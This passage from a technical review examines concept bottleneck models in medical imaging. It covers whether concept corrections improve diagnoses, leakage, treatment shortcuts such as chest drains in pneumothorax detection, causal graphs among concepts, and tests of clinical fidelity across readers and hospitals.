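The abstract reports a rise from 0.876 to 0.885, but the detailed results give the starting value for that head as 0.863. The confidence intervals before and after minimal correction overlap considerably.

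Maximal correction made every model worse, and the linear model then scored below a network without concepts (0.850). Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the heads had trained on the encoder's uncertain values and could not handle near-certain ones. The procedure may also treat patients inconsistently. If two lesions have irregular margins and the encoder gives one a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, the procedure keeps the 0.7, which is on the correct side of the threshold, but changes the 0.3 to 0.99. The lesion the encoder misread then looks more suspicious than the one it read correctly, even though both have irregular margins.

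Minimal correction had no effect on the model with a side path, but maximal correction lowered its AUC to 0.851. The model's head evidently uses the named concepts, although small changes to them have little effect. Bunnell and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the minimal-correction result that the head does not use the concepts.

Ma and Gilhuijs took the models they had trained with concept labels for 10% of patients and replaced each concept prediction that was on the wrong side of its threshold. They left the head unchanged.

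| Task | Mean concept AUC | Diagnostic AUC before | Diagnostic AUC after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

The largest gain came from the model with the worst concepts. A gain depends partly on how many mistakes there are to correct and partly on how closely the concept labels match the outcome. For the lung nodules, both the concepts and the malignancy scores are radiologists' ratings, so true concept labels partly reveal what radiologists thought of the nodule as a whole. Ma and Gilhuijs call this an oracle analysis because it assumes that someone already knows which predictions are wrong. A doctor would have to find the errors, and would sometimes change a correct value by mistake.

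Corrections helped less with skin images than with birds. Shin and colleagues found that, for models trained sequentially or jointly on SkinCon, correcting concepts increased the error regardless of the order in which they were corrected. They suspect that 0-or-1 values for a limited set of concepts do not carry enough information for the diagnosis. In their main comparison, correcting every concept reduced the error to zero for birds but left it at about 29% for skin images. The bird result depends heavily on the species-wide labels, because a complete set of corrections can identify the species by itself.

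### Why a true value can make the output worse

Sometimes the value that a user enters as a correction is false. Many bird photographs do not show every part of the bird, and researchers often set the concepts for hidden parts to zero, so a bird whose black wings are behind a branch is marked as not having black wings. Shin and colleagues applied this practice to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. Reading "not mentioned" as "absent" in a medical report is the same mistake. A doctor therefore needs a way to leave a value unchanged when the image does not show whether the concept is present.

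Correcting a concept can also make the output worse if another part of the model was compensating for the error. Suppose the head predicts a grade by taking an unnamed value from a side path and adding 1 if there is a bone spur. A patient has a spur and a true grade of 2. The encoder misses the spur, but the unnamed value is 2, so the output is right. When a doctor enters the spur, the output becomes 3.

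Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_S$ is the average loss after the correction and $R_\varnothing$ the average loss before it. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes as close as one likes to satisfying the conditions for what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. The proof constructs an example, so it shows that the conditions are no guarantee but not how often they fail. In experiments, harm tended to be greater when more of the relevant concepts were missing.

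A model may have hundreds of concepts, and no doctor will check every one, so it matters how the model responds when only some are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga's training loss rewards accuracy only when every concept has its true value. Verghese and colleagues found that this loss reduced harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. They added a penalty for any correction that raises the loss while other corrections remain to be made. Using both terms substantially reduced harm from partial corrections without reducing accuracy.

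However, harm from a partial correction does not prove that the head is wrong, because two values may share an error that cancels out until someone corrects only one of them, as with the tumour volumes in Tarek and colleagues' model. For such concepts, it would be safer for the software to require both values before updating the output.

### The robot experiments

Medical data make it hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model, the labels or a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore used drawings of robots that belong to one of two types, Glorps and Drents. Features such as the shape of the head and feet determine the type by a rule that the researchers know but the models are not given. There are 7,680 different robots, which come in 71 colour schemes. An ordinary network without concepts identified the type correctly 88% of the time.

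The researchers compared five sets of concepts. One contained the seven concepts in the true rule. Another contained twelve concepts that people might list after seeing a sample of robots, with six kinds of foot instead of one distinction between pointed and flat feet. The other three came from automated methods. CLIP labelled the twelve concepts in one, a language model wrote the concepts for another, and the third consisted of single words that CLIP ranked.

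Corrections also came from three sources: the true labels, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that looked at the picture. The researchers corrected at most one, at most three, or all concepts, and only for robots where a correction was reasonably likely to change the answer. The table shows the standard model's accuracy before any correction and after correcting all concepts. For the automated sets, the standard model was a label-free model, which learns its concepts from CLIP's ratings.

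| Concepts | No correction | True labels | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Listed from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Listed from a sample, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

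Corrections made the model more accurate than the ordinary network when its concepts came from the true rule. When the concepts were listed from a sample, the model's accuracy stayed about two percentage points below that network's, even with every concept value correct. The sample included only six of the ten kinds of foot. For robots with the other four kinds, every foot concept was correctly marked "absent", so the head could not determine whether the foot was pointed. The fully corrected model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

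With automated concepts, true labels made the model much worse. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three other designs: a concept embedding model; ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution; and ECBM, which learns concepts and output together. True labels significantly lowered the accuracy of all four designs on all three automated sets, except that the concept embedding model's accuracy did not change significantly when CLIP had labelled the concepts. That model lost only about 0.2 points on the other two sets, partly because it needed corrections for only about 5% of robots.

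To find out why, the researchers re-entered each model's own answers. If the model gave "square head" a probability of 0.7, they entered "present", as if a user had confirmed it. This changes no answer, so a prediction head that uses only the answers should give the same output. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots that received corrections, with the result for the model's own answers before each slash and the result for the true labels after it.

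| Concepts | Standard | Concept embedding | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true rule | 0.0 / +25.4 | −16.4 / +18.0 | −15.3 / +3.2 | −11.2 / −1.6 |
| Listed from a sample | 0.0 / +27.7 | −18.0 / +9.3 | −17.7 / −6.7 | −6.0 / +3.5 |
| Listed from a sample, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 / −14.7 | −3.6 / −1.0 | −13.8 / −9.7 | −44.5 / −43.2 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 / −7.8 | −5.1 / −3.7 | −17.1 / −15.3 | −42.3 / −42.9 |
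| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 / −5.2 | −5.3 / −4.1 | −17.0 / −15.2 | −40.2 / −41.7 |

In the bottom three rows, replacing concept values with true labels did about as much damage as replacing them with the answers the model had already given. The damage must therefore come mostly from the replacement itself rather than from the new value. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models relied on leakage, which any replacement destroys.

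This probably explains much of the loss, but replacement can also give the head an unfamiliar input, as in Bunnell and colleagues' maximal corrections. Retraining the head on replaced values would help separate the two causes. ECBM is a special case because it predicts the type directly from the image until someone makes a correction, and from the concepts afterwards. Its large losses reflect this switch.

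The own-answers test is easy to run because it needs no reference labels. A hospital could take the findings that a model displays as present or absent, re-enter them unchanged, and count how often the diagnosis changes. Each change would identify a patient for whom the displayed findings do not account for the output.

The pattern also appeared in real images. On Derm7pt skin images, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a standard model trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model's accuracy started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8%. In a single run on 25 bird species, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5%.

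### Who makes the correction

The simulated expert and the language model were each right about 80% of the time on the concepts people had chosen. But averaged over the experiments with those concepts, the standard model recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections with the expert's corrections and only 11% with the language model's. The difference came from a single concept, whether the robot has knees. The encoder could not detect knees at all, so this concept needed correction most often. The expert was right about it 80% of the time, while the language model was right 50% of the time.

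Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the two sets of answers about knees. The table shows accuracy with at most one correction per robot, using the concepts from the true rule. Accuracy without corrections was 84.5%.

| Source of corrections | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers about knees | 88.5% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers about knees | 84.0% |

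Swapping the answers on any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, so the 11% is weak evidence of what language models can do now. The mechanism also applies to human experts, who may be weakest on the findings that the encoder gets wrong. The expert's corrections raised accuracy to 88.6% when limited to one per robot, but only to 86.0% when all of them were made, because each further answer had a one in five chance of being wrong.

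### What a rising curve leaves open

A rising intervention curve shows that true concept values improve the output on average, but attributing the improvement to the named concepts requires a control that rules out other explanations. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles which label goes with which concept while changing the same number of values, and accuracy is much lower than with correctly matched labels. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) enters deliberately wrong values, which should make the output worse if it depends on the concepts. A concept embedding model gained less from true values and lost less from false ones than the paper's own design did, which is expected if part of the embedding model's information bypasses the concepts.

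Developers can also produce a rising curve by training for it. Laguna and colleagues started with an ordinary network that had never seen concept labels, and trained a small probe to read concepts from its internal values $z$. To enter corrected concepts $c'$, they searched for new internal values close to the old ones from which the probe $q$ would read the correction:

$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \; \lambda L_C(q(\tilde{z}), c') + d(z, \tilde{z})$$

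where $d$ is the distance between the old and new values. On chest X-rays, where the task was to say whether a patient had any abnormal finding, such corrections did not help the original network. The researchers then retrained only the layers after $z$, rewarding accuracy after correction. Corrections now helped, and by more than they helped a standard concept bottleneck model. The part of the network that processes the image had not changed, and the mean concept AUC was 0.744 after retraining, compared with 0.743 before. The improvement in the curve was therefore no evidence of better concepts.

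Some corrections produce combinations of concept values that cannot occur in a patient. If a model estimates end-diastolic and end-systolic volumes of 120 and 50 mL for a small heart whose true volumes are 45 and 20 mL, correcting only the end-diastolic volume leaves a ventricle that holds more blood after contracting than before, with an EF of −11%. Goyal and colleagues note that changing one concept alone may be impossible when concepts exclude each other. Koh and colleagues avoided some of these conflicts on birds by correcting related concepts as a group, so that a wing the user marks as black cannot also stay red. With a learned head, an impossible combination seldom produces an output as obviously wrong as a negative EF. The output may look plausible even though the head has never trained on a similar case.

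A gain also doesn't show that the encoder measured the concept, because a correction discards the encoder's value. Suppose a developer replaces the knee encoder with a coin toss for each finding and keeps an independently trained head. The grades are useless at first, but after ten corrections they are exactly as accurate as they would be with the best possible encoder. In the robot experiments, the encoder detected knees no better than chance, yet correcting that concept helped more than correcting any other. When the researchers forced the head to give knees no weight, accuracy before correction rose, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

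Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the patient. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise points out that a model can show exactly how it gets from its concepts to its output even if no such connection exists in the world.

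## Whether a concept plays its claimed role in the disease

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from chest X-rays, and one of its concepts is "chest drain", a tube that lets out the trapped air. If a doctor changes this concept from absent to present, the predicted probability of pneumothorax rises, even though inserting a real drain treats the condition and usually re-expands the lung.

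Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, define one variable as a direct cause of another if forcing the first to take different values changes the likelihood of the second, with all else held constant. Correcting a concept changes its value only inside the model. Showing that the finding causes the disease would require changing the finding in patients, or evidence that can stand in for such an experiment.

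*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* calls a model causally transparent if a user can follow its steps from concepts to output, and causally reliable if those steps match real-world cause and effect. A model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough" may be transparent, but a patient who mistook coughing for a cause of cancer might conclude that cough medicine lowers the risk.

### Five roles a concept can have

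| Role | Arrows in words | Example | Evidence the role needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause or risk factor | The concept leads to the disease | Smoking and lung cancer | A trial that changes the concept or, where that would be unethical, long-term studies that account for other differences between people |
| Sign | The disease leads to the concept | Missing lung markings in pneumothorax | A comparison of patients with and without the disease, using an independent test such as CT |
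| Part of the definition | A rule leads from the concept to the category | Heart volumes and ejection fraction | The written definition |
| Consequence of treatment | The disease leads to a doctor's decision, which leads to the concept | Chest drain and pneumothorax | Records of when doctors treated the patient and took the image |
| Marker with a shared cause | A third factor leads to both the concept and the disease | Vitamin D and skin cancer | An association that disappears among people with equal exposure to the third factor |

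In an example from Castro and colleagues, sunlight raises vitamin D levels and also damages skin cells. Vitamin D levels therefore predict the damage, but taking supplements would not cause it.

A concept's role also depends on what the model predicts. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole cannot change a biopsy result, so an irregular border is a sign of the cancer when the model predicts biopsy results. If the model instead predicts whether a dermatologist judged the mole "suspicious", the border is one of the causes of the label, because editing the photograph could change that judgement. Similarly, bone spurs are part of the definition of the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, so a model may compute the grade from them whether or not spurs damage the joint. The glioblastoma categories also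 follow from written rules, so their link to tumour measurements needs no causal evidence.

Diagnosis mostly infers causes from their effects. Missing lung markings are good evidence of a pneumothorax because the disease causes their absence. A valid sign must be more common in patients with the disease than in those without it, for a reason that will still hold in new patients. It does not have to be something doctors could treat.

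A sign can still mislead when something other than the disease also produces it. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* gives the example of a classifier that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain shrinkage alone. Brains also shrink with age, so the classifier may do worse on younger patients with the disease and on healthy older people. Age is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables, because it both shrinks the brain and raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Giving the model the patient's age would let it account for the shrinkage expected at that age.

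### A treatment that predicts the disease

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examined a network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, although 80% of those in the test set had one. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without. The cases without drains matter more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

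How well a drain predicts the disease depends on which patients a hospital X-rays, and when. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) gives drain counts for two sets of images from a Munich hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives them for the NIH test set. The last column is calculated for a model whose only input is whether the image shows a drain.

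| Images | Drain among pneumothoraces | Drain among other images | AUC from the drain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, patients lying down | 1,082 of 1,476 (73%) | 627 of 4,782 (13%) | 0.80 |
| NIH | 1,692 of 2,665 (63%) | 10,494 of 22,931 (46%) | 0.59 |
| Munich, emergency unit | None | None | 0.50 |

In the first group, 63% of images with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 9% of images without one. In the emergency unit, the concept is useless. An encoder could recognise drains perfectly in all three places, use the right pixels and respond properly to corrections, so none of the earlier tests would reveal the problem. The NIH row is the least certain because a program labelled the drains in images without pneumothorax, and Pedersen and colleagues saw drains in three images that it had marked as having none.

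Trained networks show the same dependence. Rudolph and colleagues tested CheXNet, a network trained on the NIH images. In the emergency unit, its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for the consensus of three radiology residents. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a network on images from Stanford. On Stanford images, its AUC was 0.85 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without. On NIH images, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66, a gap roughly twice as large.

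Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately reversed the pattern. They trained a network on images in which 75% of pneumothoraces had a drain and most other images had none. The AUC was 0.995 on test images where every pneumothorax had a drain and no other image did, but 0.226 where only the images without pneumothorax had drains. A model that detected only drains would score 1 on the first test set and 0 on the second.

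Kina and Petersen then adjusted the predictions separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The AUC became 0.73 on both tests, so the network had learned something about the lung itself, but the drain's influence on its predictions had overridden this. The correction requires knowing whether each patient has a drain. A concept bottleneck model could include "drain" as a concept to make this correction, without ever counting it as evidence of disease.

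Training on the location of the disease is another remedy. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared two networks on images from the Munich hospital. The first had outlines of the collapsed lung's edge for 47% of its positive training images, and its AUC was 0.17 higher for pneumothoraces with drains than for those without. The second had outlines for all of its positive training images, and the gap was 0.06. The second network also trained on images from more hospitals, which may explain part of the reduction in the gap.

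### Removing hidden common causes

Rudolph and colleagues call the drain a confounder, although it is strictly a consequence of the disease and of the decision to treat it. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) deal with unrecorded common causes, such as image blur, which could affect both what the encoder receives and how a reader labels the concepts. They found on artificial data that the resulting error in the concepts does not vanish as the dataset grows.

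Their remedy is to replace each concept label with its average among cases with the same output, then train the encoder on these averages. This removes any influence unrelated to the output, but a serious side effect is that all cases with the same output get the same label. In the earlier lung nodule example, every malignant nodule would receive a spiculation label of 0.8 and every benign one 0.1, whatever its edge looks like. An encoder could then fit the concept labels by recognising the diagnosis, as with the species-wide bird labels. The method also assumes that the hidden factor is independent of the diagnosis, so it cannot deal with treatment.

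### Concepts arranged in a causal graph

In a standard concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds directly into the output. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a design that instead arranges the concepts in a graph, built in three steps, with arrows from causes to effects.

1. They choose the concepts. If a dataset has none, a language model proposes them and a model like CLIP labels the images.
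2. A causal discovery algorithm searches for the graph that best fits the statistical dependencies among the concepts. It leaves some connections without a direction, because the data fit either one.
3. A language model reads retrieved documents and gives each of these connections a direction or deletes it. The researchers ask each question ten times and keep the most frequent answer.

The model predicts concepts that have no causes in the graph directly from the image. It computes every other concept $V_i$ from its direct causes, which are called its parents:

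$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j$$

A small network calculates the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ for each image $x$. If smoking leads to bronchitis and bronchitis to breathlessness, correcting "smoker" can change the values for both bronchitis and breathlessness. Correcting "bronchitis" stops "smoker" from affecting it, so smoking can no longer affect breathlessness through bronchitis.

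The researchers tested the graph-building steps on simulated data from five published networks whose true arrows are known. The table counts wrong connections.

| Network | True arrows | Every concept linked only to the output | Discovery algorithm | Algorithm and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Proteins in cells | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Car insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
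| Patient monitoring | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailstorms | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

Most of the improvement came from the discovery algorithm. The language model helped most with the protein network, but there the researchers supplied the documents themselves, apparently including the paper that published the network, and a new disease would have no such paper. Without documents, the number of errors was 12.

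A test with coloured digits shows how a correct graph can help. Every odd digit was green in training, but every even digit was green in testing. The language model correctly deleted the graph's link between colour and oddness. The model using this graph still failed at first because its encoder had learned the misleading colours, but entering the true digit raised its accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement among the models compared.

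The only medical images in the study were chest X-rays for pneumothorax. The model was 80.5% accurate, about the same as a network without concepts (80.0%). A language model proposed the concepts, and nobody knows the true graph, so this result does not test whether the model's arrows are correct.

In another experiment, the researchers reversed, added or removed arrows at random in the five simulated networks. Accuracy was at most 1.6 percentage points lower when they altered all the arrows than when they altered 5%. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the arrows are right, though the researchers also present the result as robustness. The model can compensate for altered arrows because its weights come from the image, and the researchers prove that it can approximate any prediction whatever the graph.

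A correct arrow can still have an implausible weight. In the paper's example from the lung disease network, the model predicts that a patient has lung cancer but no breathlessness. It predicts no breathlessness because it gives "tuberculosis or lung cancer" a strong negative weight, although both diseases tend to make people breathless.

### A radiologist's associations for chest X-rays

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, based the causal links in their model, XpertCausal, on one radiologist's ratings. The model has 11 concepts, such as "mass", "opacities" and "enlarged heart", and six target labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), cardiac failure, suspicious malignancy and no relevant finding. Of the 66 concept-label pairs, the radiologist rated 10 as strongly associated,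 11 as weakly associated and 45 as not associated.

The arrows run from disease to finding. Each disease $j$ that a patient has gets an independent chance $\eta_{jk}$ of producing finding $k$, and a further chance $\lambda_k$ covers everything else:

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

In an invented example, pneumonia produces opacities with probability 0.5, cardiac failure with probability 0.3 and other causes with probability 0.1. A patient with pneumonia alone has opacities with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. To make a diagnosis, the model reverses the calculation with Bayes' rule. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and there are no other diseases to consider, seeing opacities raises the probability of pneumonia to 38%. If the patient is known to have cardiac failure, it rises only to 17%, because cardiac failure could already explain the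 opacities, and a doctor would reason similarly.

Rafferty and colleagues trained and tested the model on 40,083 X-rays with reports. They compared it with a version that used the same concept encoder but could learn an arrow between any disease and any finding.

| Measure | Radiologist's arrows | All arrows allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean diagnostic AUC | 0.797 | 0.763 |
| Average weight, strong associations | 0.73 | 0.58 |
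| Average weight, weak associations | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Average weight, no association | 0 | 0.09 |

A decision tree on the same concepts had an AUC of 0.736. The unconstrained version learned some absurd arrows, including one of strength 0.46 from pneumothorax to "unremarkable". The constrained version could not learn these, so the constraints guaranteed its weight of zero in the last row.

The higher AUC is better evidence that the radiologist's knowledge helped. But the two versions also started training from different weights, one from the radiologist's ratings and the other from equal values, and the paper gives no margins of error. A third version with 21 arrows chosen at random would show whether the improvement came from the medical content or just from having fewer arrows.

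Rafferty and colleagues acknowledge that their set of concepts is small, that one radiologist designed both the concepts and the ratings, and that they have not yet tested the model on outside data or asked radiologists to judge its explanations. They consider the reliance on one radiologist less serious because the concepts are standard findings. But radiologists who agree on what an opacity is may still disagree about which diseases produce it.

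The labels are also a problem because a program extracted both the concepts and the diagnoses from the same reports, so one sentence, such as "consolidation consistent with pneumonia", can supply both. Some concepts also nearly repeat the diagnosis. Pleural effusion is a pleural disease by definition, so the arrow between them does not describe a disease producing a sign. "Suspicious malignancy" is a radiologist's judgement, and digitally removing the mass would probably change it, so that arrow should run from the mass to the label under Castro and colleagues' test.

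### Why an expert's graph is not causal evidence

The radiologist rated how strongly findings and diseases are associated, and the model turned every rating into an arrow from disease to finding. One weak association, between pleural effusion and "mass", became an arrow meaning that fluid around the lung produces a mass. That can be right, since trapped fluid sometimes looks like a mass, but a tumour can also cause the fluid, and a single rating cannot distinguish these cases.

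Data from ordinary care may not distinguish them either. Consider 1,000 imaginary patients:

| | Finding | No finding |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 160 | 40 |
| No disease | 80 | 720 |

When 20% of patients have a disease, 24% have a finding and 16% have both, the data perfectly fit a graph in which the disease causes the finding and 80% of patients with the disease develop the finding. They fit just as well a graph in which the finding causes the disease and two thirds of patients with the finding develop the disease. A graph in which the two share a cause could also fit perfectly.

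The two graphs predict different results if doctors remove the finding from everyone. Under the first, 200 patients still have the disease. Under the second, the rate falls to that of people without the finding, 40 in 760, so about 53 patients have the disease. Researchers could distinguish the graphs with a trial, but not with more records of the same kind. With three or more variables, the pattern of dependencies can rule out some graphs, but several often remain, which is why the discovery algorithm left some connections without a direction.

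Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about such graphs in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their design also restricts a model to connections that an expert has chosen, but they state that they impose no causal assumptions and use causality only as an analogy. In one of their graphs, arrows lead from facial features such as high cheekbones towards "smiling". This is a sensible way to recognise a smile, even though it is the smile that lifts the cheeks.

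Most causal links between concepts and diseases in a diagnostic model don't need to be tested in a trial, because doctors don't treat the disease by changing the concept. For example, they treat pneumonia by treating the infection, not the opacities it causes on a chest X-ray. The exceptions are concepts that a doctor or patient might try to change. If a model's display lists "smoker" and "mass" as reasons to suspect lung cancer, it could label smoking as a risk factor and the mass as a sign, and show the evidence for each.

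## Clinical fidelity across readers, patients and hospitals

A chest X-ray model that displays "mass" helps a radiologist only if the label means what radiologists mean by it. Clinical fidelity requires that a concept follow its written clinical definition, keep that meaning across scanners, hospitals and patients, and improve the decision it is meant to support when shown to clinicians. Each requirement needs its own test. For example, an encoder could recognise irregular margins perfectly at every hospital without helping radiologists, who can already see them.

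### Testing a concept against its definition

The BI-RADS vocabulary for breast imaging defines its terms precisely enough to test a model's concepts against them. On ultrasound, a mass is "parallel" if it is wider than it is tall, and a margin that is not sharply outlined can be indistinct, angular, microlobulated or spiculated. A developer can give several radiologists the images and the definitions and ask them to record each finding. They should not see the model's predictions or the biopsy results, because a reader who knows that a mass was cancer is more likely to see spikes on its edge. Some definitions can be checked without readers, since a model that labels a lesion 12 mm wide and 8 mm tall "not parallel" is wrong by measurement alone.

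*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's concepts with those of practising clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles and selected features from a fixed list to justify each diagnosis. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of features with the Dice coefficient. If each set contains two features and they have one in common, the score is 0.5. The average score was 0.27 between a clinician and the model, and 0.28 between two clinicians.

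Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment. The model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement this low cannot show that anyone followed the definitions. The clinicians were also justifying a diagnosis rather than listing everything they saw, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the model. *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (2024), on tumours in the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, likewise reports that its concepts align well with the judgement of senior doctors and help junior ones.

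Other researchers have asked experts to rate a model's written explanations. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, built MedCBR, which predicts a diagnosis and a set of BI-RADS concepts from a breast image. A language model then receives both, along with a summary of the BI-RADS guideline, and writes an explanation. One radiologist, who did not know the biopsy results, rated 20 randomly chosen cases on three scales:

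- whether the explanation interpreted each predicted concept correctly
- whether it combined the concepts coherently
- whether the final BI-RADS category followed from them

The table gives the ratings for ultrasound. The last column shows the share of cancers each model detected in a larger set of images. Qwen2.5-VL and MedGemma are vision-language models that received the image and the guideline directly.

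| Model | Interpretation | Combination | Category | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| MedGemma | 100% | 100% | 99% | 35% |
| MedCBR | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86.0% | 82.5% |

The two models with the best-rated explanations missed about two thirds of the cancers. This can happen because the scales measure whether an explanation applies the guideline correctly to the findings it names, not whether those findings are in the image. "Spiculated margins suggest cancer" is a correct reading of BI-RADS even if the mass is smooth. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that the general models may have named whichever findings gave the simplest explanation.

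The study is also small. Even if an explanation method passed all 20 cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Only one radiologist gave ratings, so the study can't show how much they depend on the rater.

### Testing concepts at an outside hospital

To test whether a concept keeps its meaning elsewhere, a developer needs images from a hospital that contributed no training data, and clinicians who label them using the same written definitions. The results should give the error for each concept, broken down by scanner and patient group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a rash, 900 with light skin and 100 with dark skin. If an encoder detects redness in 90% of the patients with light skin and 50% of those with dark skin, its overall detection rate is 86%, which doesn't show that it misses half the patients with dark skin.

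Checking diagnostic accuracy at the new hospital is not enough, because diagnoses can remain accurate even when the concepts are wrong. If the hospital's ultrasound settings make every heart look 10% too small in each dimension, the volumes come out 27% too low but the ejection fractions stay correct. Staff would notice nothing wrong, but a cardiologist using the volumes to look for enlarged ventricles would miss some of them.

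A learned head can also diagnose correctly despite a failed concept for other reasons. It may rely on leaked information that still predicts the diagnosis at the new site. It may also have learned to call a mass malignant if it is either irregular or spiculated, so losing one of these concepts seldom changes the result. *ReCAP* (2026), which studies models that acquire concepts one at a time, finds that a correct diagnosis does not imply a reliable explanation and recommends evaluating the two separately.

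*Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Pang, Ke and colleagues, tested concept models on outside images but reported results only for the final classification. One task was to identify five types of white blood cell from 11 concepts, such as granule colour. The outside images came from laboratories that used different stains and imaging devices. The other task was to distinguish malignant from benign skin conditions.

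The researchers also tried to make the models more robust. They asked a pathologist to rank how much each concept matters for each cell type, and took a similar ranking for skin from earlier work. They added a training penalty that made the output depend strongly on the important concepts and weakly on the unimportant ones. The table shows macro F1, averaged here over the six model designs they tested.

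| Images | Standard model | Model with clinical ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, original source | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Blood cells, first outside set | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| Blood cells, second outside set | 47.1% | 51.9% |
| Skin, original source | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Skin, outside set | 55.0% | 57.8% |

The ranking helped a little, and more than a random ranking did, which suggests that its medical content mattered. But the gains are small compared with the losses, and many of the confidence intervals overlap.

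Without concept scores, the cause of the losses is unclear. Pathologists recognise eosinophils, a type of cell, by their red granules. Under a new stain, the encoder may have predicted the colour incorrectly, or it may have predicted the colour correctly while the head relied on something else. These faults need different remedies. A concept score was possible for the skin images because the SkinCon dataset includes expert concept labels for the same outside set.

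A concept model that is more accurate than an ordinary network can also lose that advantage at a new clinic. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2024 melanoma model and tested it on images from a clinic excluded from training. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for melanomas and for moles, fell from 86.5% to 76.9%, while an ordinary network's fell from 83.6% to 77.1%.

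Methods that need fewer labels may be especially vulnerable to changes in the patient population. Ma and Gilhuijs acknowledge that the concept frequencies their encoder learns to match may reflect the patients in one dataset. They tested their method on public collections of past cases and call for tests on new patients from other hospitals.

### Comparing decisions with and without concepts

The effect on decisions requires a reader study, in which people diagnose the same kinds of cases with different amounts of help. A complete design has four groups:

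| Group | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| No aid | – |
| The model's diagnosis | The value of the model's answer |
| The diagnosis and the concepts | What seeing the concepts adds |
| The diagnosis and concepts that users can edit | What editing adds |

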